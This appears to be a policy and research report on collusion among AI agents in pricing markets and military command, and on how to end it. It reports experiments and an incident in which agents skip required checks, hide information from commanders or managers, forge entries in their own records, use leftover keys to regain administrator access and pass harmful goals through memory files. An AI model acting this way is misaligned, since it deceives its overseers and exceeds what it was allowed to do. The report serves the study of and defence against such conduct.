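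Holding the firm responsible would solve much of this, since a petrol retailer remains the same company even if it renames its agent. Idowu and colleagues worry that this could punish firms for behaviour they never programmed. But the firm chooses the agent and keeps the extra profit, so it is better placed than its customers to bear the cost. Where sellers can easily open new accounts, a platform could require a deposit that they lose if their agents collude.

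Some of the methods conflict. Sanctions need stable identities, but Idowu and colleagues also suggest changing agents' names so that they cannot form lasting partnerships. A platform could use both methods by showing other agents temporary names while keeping a private record of who owns each one.

### Useful coordination and honest price cuts

The main objection to these measures, the boundary problem, is that they may also prevent tanker-sharing, honest price matching and other behaviour that helps customers. Institutional AI treats simultaneous changes in output as a warning sign, but honest firms also change output together when costs rise. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties could make agents avoid legitimate cooperation.

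The objection applies most strongly to limits on how often sellers can change prices. In the example with a monthly discount factor of 0.9, punishment deters cheating as long as it begins within six months. Making sellers wait a day or a week between changes would therefore delay honest price cuts and do almost nothing to break up the cartel.

Institutional AI starts with warnings and gives firms a way to recover, which limits the damage from false alarms but doesn't prevent them. In the 90 runs, the Controller also refused 244 requests for suspensions because the coordination had not lasted long enough. It still issued 427 fines, and nobody knows how many were deserved.

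A better approach is to regulate the information that agents share. The RealPage settlement restricts the use of rivals' confidential data but leaves landlords free to cut rents at any time. For the petrol stations, a platform could limit messages to delivery times and quantities. It could also sort the delivery times itself, so that agents could not hide a price in the sequence. The stations could still share a tanker, although they would need a person to arrange anything unusual.

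The certification paper responds to a related objection that companies should not hold AI agents to a stricter standard than human managers, who may legally follow a competitor's prices. It again replies that agents make tacit collusion easier to sustain. That is a good reason to test agents before they set prices, but a weak reason to ban them from matching a rival's price. A regulator could instead test agents with Tran and Yu's forced price cuts in a simulated copy of the market, and restrict only those that enforce high prices.

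## Keeping interacting military AI systems under human command

Most remedies for collusion in markets rely on a platform or regulator with power over all the sellers, but nobody has such power over two hostile armies. Neither army will hand over its AI agents for testing, because a rival that knows how they behave can learn how to beat them. A market regulator can wait for evidence of high prices and then make the sellers compensate their customers, but no later penalty can undo a war that began with a mistaken missile strike.

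Within a single army, though, the commander has more power than any platform. The commander decides which agents the army uses, what they can see and when they must stop. An army can therefore take most of the measures below without its opponent's agreement. These measures should work best against agents that mislead their own commander, because escalation and unauthorised truces also depend on the other side's agents.

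### Testing systems together before buying them

The main American policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic operational tests, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, orders officials to plan a test range for national-security AI and draw up standard testing methods. But it defines qualities such as reliability and controllability for one system at a time, so a system could meet both definitions and still cause trouble once the army connects it to others.

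Testing every combination is impractical because an army with 12 systems has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and any software update can change the results. Testers could start with systems that share data or can send one another requests to act. The Pentagon's planned command for uncrewed systems would be a natural place for these tests. But the mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and joint testing would slow that work.

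In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva propose neutral test environments where models from different companies can interact. AI companies mostly test their own models, and no existing framework requires or helps them to test how their agents behave with a competitor's. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the International Telecommunication Union, the network of government AI safety institutes or an industry body could coordinate the work. Rival armies would be unlikely to submit their secret systems for testing. But they may well build on commercial models, which a neutral laboratory could test, although each army's own instructions and data would change how the models behave.

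Boulanin and colleagues want this done soon, because adding safety measures to a technology already widely used is often expensive and cumbersome. GCSP likewise calls for reducing the risks before armed forces deploy agents at scale. In its 2026 analysis, it expects agents to take on more intelligence work, planning, logistics and decision-making, and warns that they are being adopted amid commercial and military races.

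### Limiting channels and separating suppliers

The SIPRI essay also proposes norms for how agents treat one another, which it calls a "social contract", but leaves their content open. A first version for military agents might contain these rules:

- An agent names itself and its commander in every message.
- It treats messages from other agents as information and never as orders.
- It communicates only through channels that a person can read.
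- It refers any offer from an opposing agent to its commander.

Written instructions alone will not make agents follow such rules, so the surrounding software should enforce them where it can. For example, a drone could refuse any order that lacks an officer's cryptographic signature. This would stop an agent like the one in the Hugging Face attack that treated another agent's "GO" as permission.

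The safest starting point is to block all communication between agents and then allow only what each job needs. Drones flying close together must exchange positions and speeds, which fit into a fixed format without free text. An agent that checks a plan needs the plan and the reports behind it, but not a private conversation with the planner. The block must also cover shared files, since OpenAI's agents built their message board in a software library. These limits may stop agents from sharing something useful. If one agent recognises a false alarm and the format has no field for it, the others won't find out.

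An agent that checks another should also come from a different supplier. Suppose a planner and a checker each miss 10% of fatal flaws. Both will miss 1% of flaws if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always make the same errors, in which case the checker adds nothing. Copies of one model often make the same choices, so the share that two copies both miss may be closer to 10%.

NSPM-11 directs the military and intelligence agencies to make it easier to buy advanced models from several companies. Its stated aims are to avoid dependence on a single supplier and to get the newest models quickly, but meeting them doesn't guarantee independent checks. Two contractors can sell different products built on the same model, so a contract would have to name the underlying model. Different models can also collude if they can communicate, so agencies that use several suppliers still need to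 limit communication between the models.

### The flash crash of 2010

Boulanin and colleagues note that AI companies already use "circuit breakers", which call in a person when an agent crosses some threshold. Stock exchanges use the same term for automatic trading halts, which American regulators greatly expanded after a crash on 6 May 2010. According to SIPRI, the crash lasted 15 minutes and share values fell by about $1 trillion. Most of that fall reversed within the hour.

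According to a reconstruction by the staffs of the two American market regulators, a fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The seller's program responded to the extra trading by selling faster, and the price fell further.

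At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares were still falling, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from the shares' prices shortly before.

From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Since 2013 they have also halted the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, which happened four times in March 2020. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds that held some of the halted shares.

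The useful part of the analogy is the loop, in which each program reacted to activity that other programs had produced. The SIPRI essay describes how rival cyber agents might enter a similar loop, with the attacking agent learning to attack harder and the defending agent learning to strike back. People would be too slow to interrupt it. If each agent answers within ten seconds and an officer needs ten minutes to decide, the two sides can make 60 moves before the officer decides. A pause therefore has to start automatically and end only when a person allows it.

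Military conflict differs from a market crash in several ways that weaken the analogy. An exchange can stop all traders at once, but an army can stop only its own systems. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. Two armies may also disagree about who fired first, whereas traders all see the same price and so know when it has crossed a limit. An army may want its opponent's defences to collapse, while hardly anyone gained from the chaos in the market. Finally, the pause helped the market because buyers returned once they had time to think, but in a military crisis each side may use a pause to move its forces closer.

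A military pause should therefore be narrower than a trading halt. It could begin when a system is about to use a new type of weapon, act outside its assigned area or respond to a third attack within an hour. During the pause, the system could still shoot down incoming missiles but could not start a new attack. The army would need its own switch to trigger the pause, because NSPM-11 prohibits any company from being able to disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

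### Hotlines for accidents

A pause is more useful if the two sides can talk during it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about an accidental or unauthorised nuclear launch that could lead to war. An agreement on AI systems could require the same immediate notice when an agent attacks without permission.

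Chernavskikh and Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when a state does not realise that its action will cross a rival's threshold, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. A hotline helps with accidents and misunderstandings but not with deliberate attacks. In Payne's simulated crises, only the side that had an accident was told it was one. Rerunning those simulations with a hotline would show whether the models treat a rival's explanation of an accident as true and respond less forcefully.

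A rival has good reason to doubt such explanations, because a state could attack on purpose and blame its software. The caller can make the claim more believable by accepting a military disadvantage, such as grounding every drone of the same type while the rival watches. The line should also connect people, because agents running it could arrange an unauthorised truce. If agents do run it, both commanders would at least need to be able to read every message.

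### What governments have promised

Governments have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said explicitly that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer. In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree to do so, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

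This promise covers the final decision but not the events that lead up to it. American early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If AI helped a rival carry out a cyberattack on such a satellite during a conventional war, the United States might think the rival was attacking its nuclear deterrent. A human would still decide whether to launch, but based on a misunderstanding.

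In February 2026 governments met for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. The summit drew on an expert commission's report that, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, would bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike. The United States and China declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that this made other countries hesitate.

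UN talks on autonomous weapons made a little progress in November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opponents including the United States and Russia prevented the 128 states in the UN's conventional weapons convention from opening treaty negotiations. The states instead gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The progress is smaller than the Swiss government suggested when it called the outcome a significant step forward. The group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, also without settling its legal force, and a single state can still block the result.

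American policy is also changing. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. In June a Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

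None of these commitments contains a published rule specifically for AI systems that interact with one another. The table lists the closest provision in each.

| Commitment | Who or what it covers | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Just over half of nuclear-armed states | A person stands between a clash of machines and a nuclear launch |
| REAIM | States that sign; not the United States or China | The experts' report asks for human responsibility from design to use |
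| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | The draft text discusses "context-appropriate human control and judgment" |
| UN report on military AI (2025) | Military AI in general; not binding | States' priorities for discussion include measures to build confidence between rivals |
| Directive 3000.09 | American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The 2012 version lists enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations as causes of failure |
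| NSPM-11 | American national-security AI | Systems must be interoperable, meaning able to work together |

Interoperability makes it easier for systems to cooperate, including in ways that nobody wants. Rules on autonomous weapons leave out most planning agents, because a person still approves the attack. A staff of agents could therefore hide a report from its commander without breaking those rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the United States treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the connections between agents under the US directive on autonomous weapons, but it could also subject much ordinary software to rules written for weapons.

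### Does the person really decide?

The commitments rely on human judgment, but a person may approve whatever the machines propose. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that military AI can shorten the time available for decisions and that advice whose reasoning is hidden can push a leader towards acting. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, adds to the pressure to approve. An officer who has to review 200 plans in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each.

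An army can measure how well such a review works by secretly including flawed plans. If 20 of the 200 plans are flawed and the officer approves 16 of those, the officer has caught only a fifth of the flaws, and the army should give the officer fewer plans or more time. The army can also have the officer set limits in advance on where, when and against what a system may act, and make inaction the default if nobody answers. An officer who approves everything has little control over the system, but still slows the exchange to human speed, which leaves time to call the other side.

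Another objection to pauses is that they favour whichever side does not pause. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, quoted by Newswav, calls this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would like everyone to show restraint but fears being the only one that does. The fear is reasonable where the first strike could settle the outcome. An army that can absorb an attack and still respond loses much less by waiting ten minutes, so protecting its forces makes pauses less risky. Letting defensive systems keep working during a pause also reduces the risk, though an opponent might use the time to prepare a larger attack.

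### What rivals could verify

Rivals might also agree to pause together. Petrol stations can keep prices high because each would notice a rival's price cut and respond, and two armies could sustain restraint in the same way. High petrol prices harm drivers, but mutual restraint approved by both governments would protect people. Armies need to verify that the other side is keeping the agreement even more than a cartel does, because the threat of a later response means little if a surprise attack could destroy the means to respond.

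*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how arms control inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. They measured the neutrons from the missiles' warheads. No comparable method exists for AI. Researchers cannot yet examine a model's internals and prove to a sceptical rival that it will behave safely, and a state could change the model after the inspection. Private companies also develop AI faster than diplomats usually negotiate. The paper acknowledges that it may be too early for AI arms control and instead suggests measures to build confidence through openness and cooperation.

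Rival states could start with agreements they can verify without inspecting each other's AI models. Radar can show whether armed drones stay at least 20 kilometres from a border, and satellites can show whether a state has grounded a fleet after an accident. Each state could also publish the conditions under which its systems pause, then demonstrate a pause in an exercise with foreign observers. This does not prove that the systems would pause in a war, but if a state later ignored its published conditions, its rivals would have an early warning. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control is much harder to check, because an observer outside the command centre cannot tell whether a person made the decision or only confirmed an AI system's choice.

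## Ending collusion after it has been found

An operator that catches its agents colluding could stop the reward, replace an agent, wipe the agents' memory, fix whatever led them to collude, or retrain the model. Most experiments on collusion end once the agents have colluded, so evidence on these remedies only began to appear in late 2026.

### How two agents learn to skip a check

Much of that evidence comes from a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed in 2026, which *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as checking whether a short program meets its specification. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. A log is usually thousands of characters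 long, but the messages can hold only about 1,000, so the only way to obey the rule is to reject every time.

The reward favours accepting the other agent's work. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was correct, regardless of how it reached that verdict. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely got 87% of its tasks right, so accepting was worth 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right and write a private note that they can read later.

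Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the logs. It appeared in 93.6% of runs across ten models, though not at the start of a run. An agent typically rejects, learns that its verdict was wrong, and then writes a note that loosens the rule. Of 100 agents built on the open model Qwen3.6, 98 wrote such a note before they first accepted without a log.

Penalizing agents for accepting faulty work is an unreliable fix. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses an extra λ points. Luo and colleagues show that agents without the log still score higher on average by accepting work than by rejecting it if λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks that agents get right. The penalty therefore has to be larger when agents do better work, exceeding about 11 points when they get 87% of their tasks right and 36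 points when they get 95% right.

Some of this may not be collusion. Some pairs make an explicit deal, as when one agent wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other pairs, each agent loosens the rule independently in response to similar feedback, which is closer to correlated failure.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what ends collusion once it has formed, using a version of the game with shorter conversations. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the memories of 15 pairs after the second episode in which both agents accepted, then restarted each pair from that point many times, with one change each time. The table gives the share of later episodes, usually five per run, in which both agents accepted without the logs.

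| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
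| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Only past messages removed, reward stops | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Only private notes removed, reward stops | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Only reasons for verdicts removed, reward stops | 26% | 99% | 100% |

The agents needed the reward to start colluding, since pairs that had never received one never colluded, but they did not need it to continue. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." An audit message that named the violation sharply reduced collusion in only one model.

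Replacing one agent reduced measured collusion to zero because the newcomer always rejected, and collusion was defined as both agents accepting. But the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its verdicts. An operator that looked only for mutual acceptance would have thought the problem was solved. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. This happened even when the newcomer was a different model, with collusion forming again within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs.

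The collusion seems to persist more because each agent believes a summary is good enough than because it is loyal to its partner. GPT-6-Luna agents accepted summaries just as often after they were told that their partner was new. In a small extra test, an auditor asked colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The agents answered truthfully all 60 times, even though doing so lost their partner 10 points.

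Wiping both memories ended collusion in every pair, provided the reward had also stopped. A partial wipe that removed past messages worked completely with GPT-6-Luna but not at all with DeepSeek, so an operator can't assume that a partial wipe that works on one model will work on another.

The most reliable remedy was to repair the rule. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs now fitted in a message and planted errors in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, even though the agents kept all their memories. Once a log arrives, the verdict that follows the rule is also the one that is rewarded. The repair may work less well if sending logs takes the agents extra effort. When Luo and colleagues gave untrained agents enough room for complete logs, the agents still accepted work without one in 35% of verdicts,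 even under a lenient check.

Cahyono cites a 2022 study by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which simpler pricing programs, trained by Q-learning, stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had fitted its prices to the opponent it trained with. This suggests that replacing a seller could work for Q-learning programs but not for language models, although the Q-learning study involved pricing and the language-model study involved checking code. Cahyono also tried replacing a language-model seller in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues used. Prices left the collusive range in most periods, but only because the newcomer started above the monopoly price, so customers were no better off.

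### Memory in other places

A wipe has to cover everything the agents can write to. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, instructed an agent to pursue a harmful goal in a session where it could not carry the goal out. They then started a second agent with ordinary instructions and the first one's memory. In 71% of runs, the first agent saved the goal and the second carried it out. When another model screened the memories, the figure fell to 34%. Removing the memory tool cut it only to 11%, because agents saved the goal in ordinary files instead. The researchers supplied the goals, so these figures measure how easily a goal can pass between agents, not how often agents would adopt one by themselves.

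OpenAI rebuilt its software library in July, which erased the first message board. Agents then started the second by writing messages as folder names. The rebuild did not change the model, which kept anything it had learned from the first board. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents built on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the library's cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

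### Retraining the agents

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule in Shi's game. During training, a correct verdict based on a complete log earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Without the log, rejecting earned nothing and accepting lost 1 point, even if the work was correct. Over ten episodes on new tasks, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents did their own tasks about as well (86.5% correct, compared with 87% before). To maintain that accuracy, the training also had to reward them for their own tasks, as a version trained without this reward got fewer right.

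The training also worked when the partner was untrained. A trained agent accepted without a log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. But the trained agents began each test with empty memories. The experiment therefore shows that training can prevent collusion in this game, but not whether it would stop an agent from colluding once its memory is full of accepted shortcuts.

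*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested training as a way to reduce collusion in a simulated investment firm. One agent gathers information, including a secret tip about a merger. A second recommends a trade, and a third decides and reports to a manager. Across seven models, teams traded on the tip in 68% of runs, and in 62% they also hid the reason and kept up the deception when the manager asked. Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, reduced these figures to 37% and 30%.

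Their second method, weak-to-strong distillation, uses a small model trained for honesty as the teacher of a larger one. The larger model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Persistent deception fell from 80% to 3% in one condition, where the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions stressed ethics. That is one of 20 combinations of instructions and pressure, so it is a poor guide to the average effect.

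Either kind of training could teach agents only to look compliant. Luo and colleagues' check compares what an agent received with the environment's own copy of the log, so an invented log would fail. But agents in the Hugging Face attack learned to fake the recorded results of their own commands. If agents could fake the log that the check relies on, training would reward them for it. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can only add to. Honesty training has a similar weakness because a model judges the agents' reports. The fall in insider trades is reassuring, though, because trades are actions, not just statements. Developers could test for this risk by giving trained agents an apparent chance to forge a log.

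### What the outside investigators could see

An operator can choose the right remedy only if it knows what happened. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed example so far of how outsiders can find this out and what limits them.

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions over a set range of dates. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

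OpenAI paid the investigators no fee but gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth. The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing. Both are reasons for caution in reading the published findings, although those findings are not flattering to OpenAI.

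The investigators spread the six days over three visits. They first worked with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then with about 285, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, with about 1,300 transcripts, they discovered that agents had forged entries in their own records. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. To check that this last set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in it.

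The transcripts also did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated times from clock readings that agents happened to see. In tests, their estimates were typically 12 seconds off, but one was off by about nine hours. OpenAI had also blocked access to the main model, so the investigators could not question it or do reruns like Cahyono's.

From these difficulties, it is possible to list what an investigator needs:

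- full transcripts of every agent involved, including its reasoning and the time of each action
- all messages and shared files, including deleted ones
- each agent's instructions, memory and rewards at the time of discovery
- a secure copy of the exact model that investigators can run
- at least one record that neither the agents nor the operator can alter

Another company's records can help link agents to an attack. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in partly because it found Hugging Face credentials among their files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

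### An order of response

The experiments support some of the steps proposed below. Those experiments used code reviews, database searches and simulated trades, so applying any of the steps to a military staff is a matter of judgment.

| Step | Pricing firm | Military operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause all the agents at once | A person sets prices | Officers take over planning; defences against incoming missiles stay on | Judgment |
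| 2. Copy the records | Save memories, messages, prompts and the model | Do the same, in a store that the unit cannot edit | Judgment, informed by the METR and Redwood investigation |
| 3. Look for the cause | Rerun saved copies with one change at a time | Do the same in a simulator | Cahyono's method |
| 4. Repair the cause | Change the instructions or data that reward high prices | Stop judging the staff by how many plans the commander approves | Experiment, in one game |
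| 5. Wipe every agent's memory and shared files | Restart all the firm's agents involved | Do the same, with an officer's summary of the current situation | Experiments on memory; judgment on the summary |
| 6. Retrain or replace the model if fresh agents collude again | Test the new agent before use | Use another supplier's model for the checker | Experiments on retraining; judgment on the supplier |
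| 7. Restart gradually | Force price cuts in a copy of the market | Hide flawed plans among the real ones | Judgment |

Speed matters most in the first step. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It stopped the hacking tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, but did not halt all training and use of the main model until 25 July. It found one more version from the same model family still running on 29 July. An operator needs a list of every copy before an emergency, or it may miss some.

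Step 4 is the weak point for a pricing firm. Its agent colludes because high prices are profitable, and the firm controls only its own agent, not its rival's. If the incentive remains, Cahyono's results suggest that even wiped agents may start colluding again. If the agents made an explicit deal, the firm should get legal advice before it contacts its rival, since the first member of a cartel to report it may avoid a fine.

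A military operator has to pause its agents carefully if they have made an unauthorised truce with an enemy's agents, because patrols that suddenly return to an area they had avoided could look like the start of an attack. The commander should decide whether to keep the truce for now, and should consider using a hotline before ending it.
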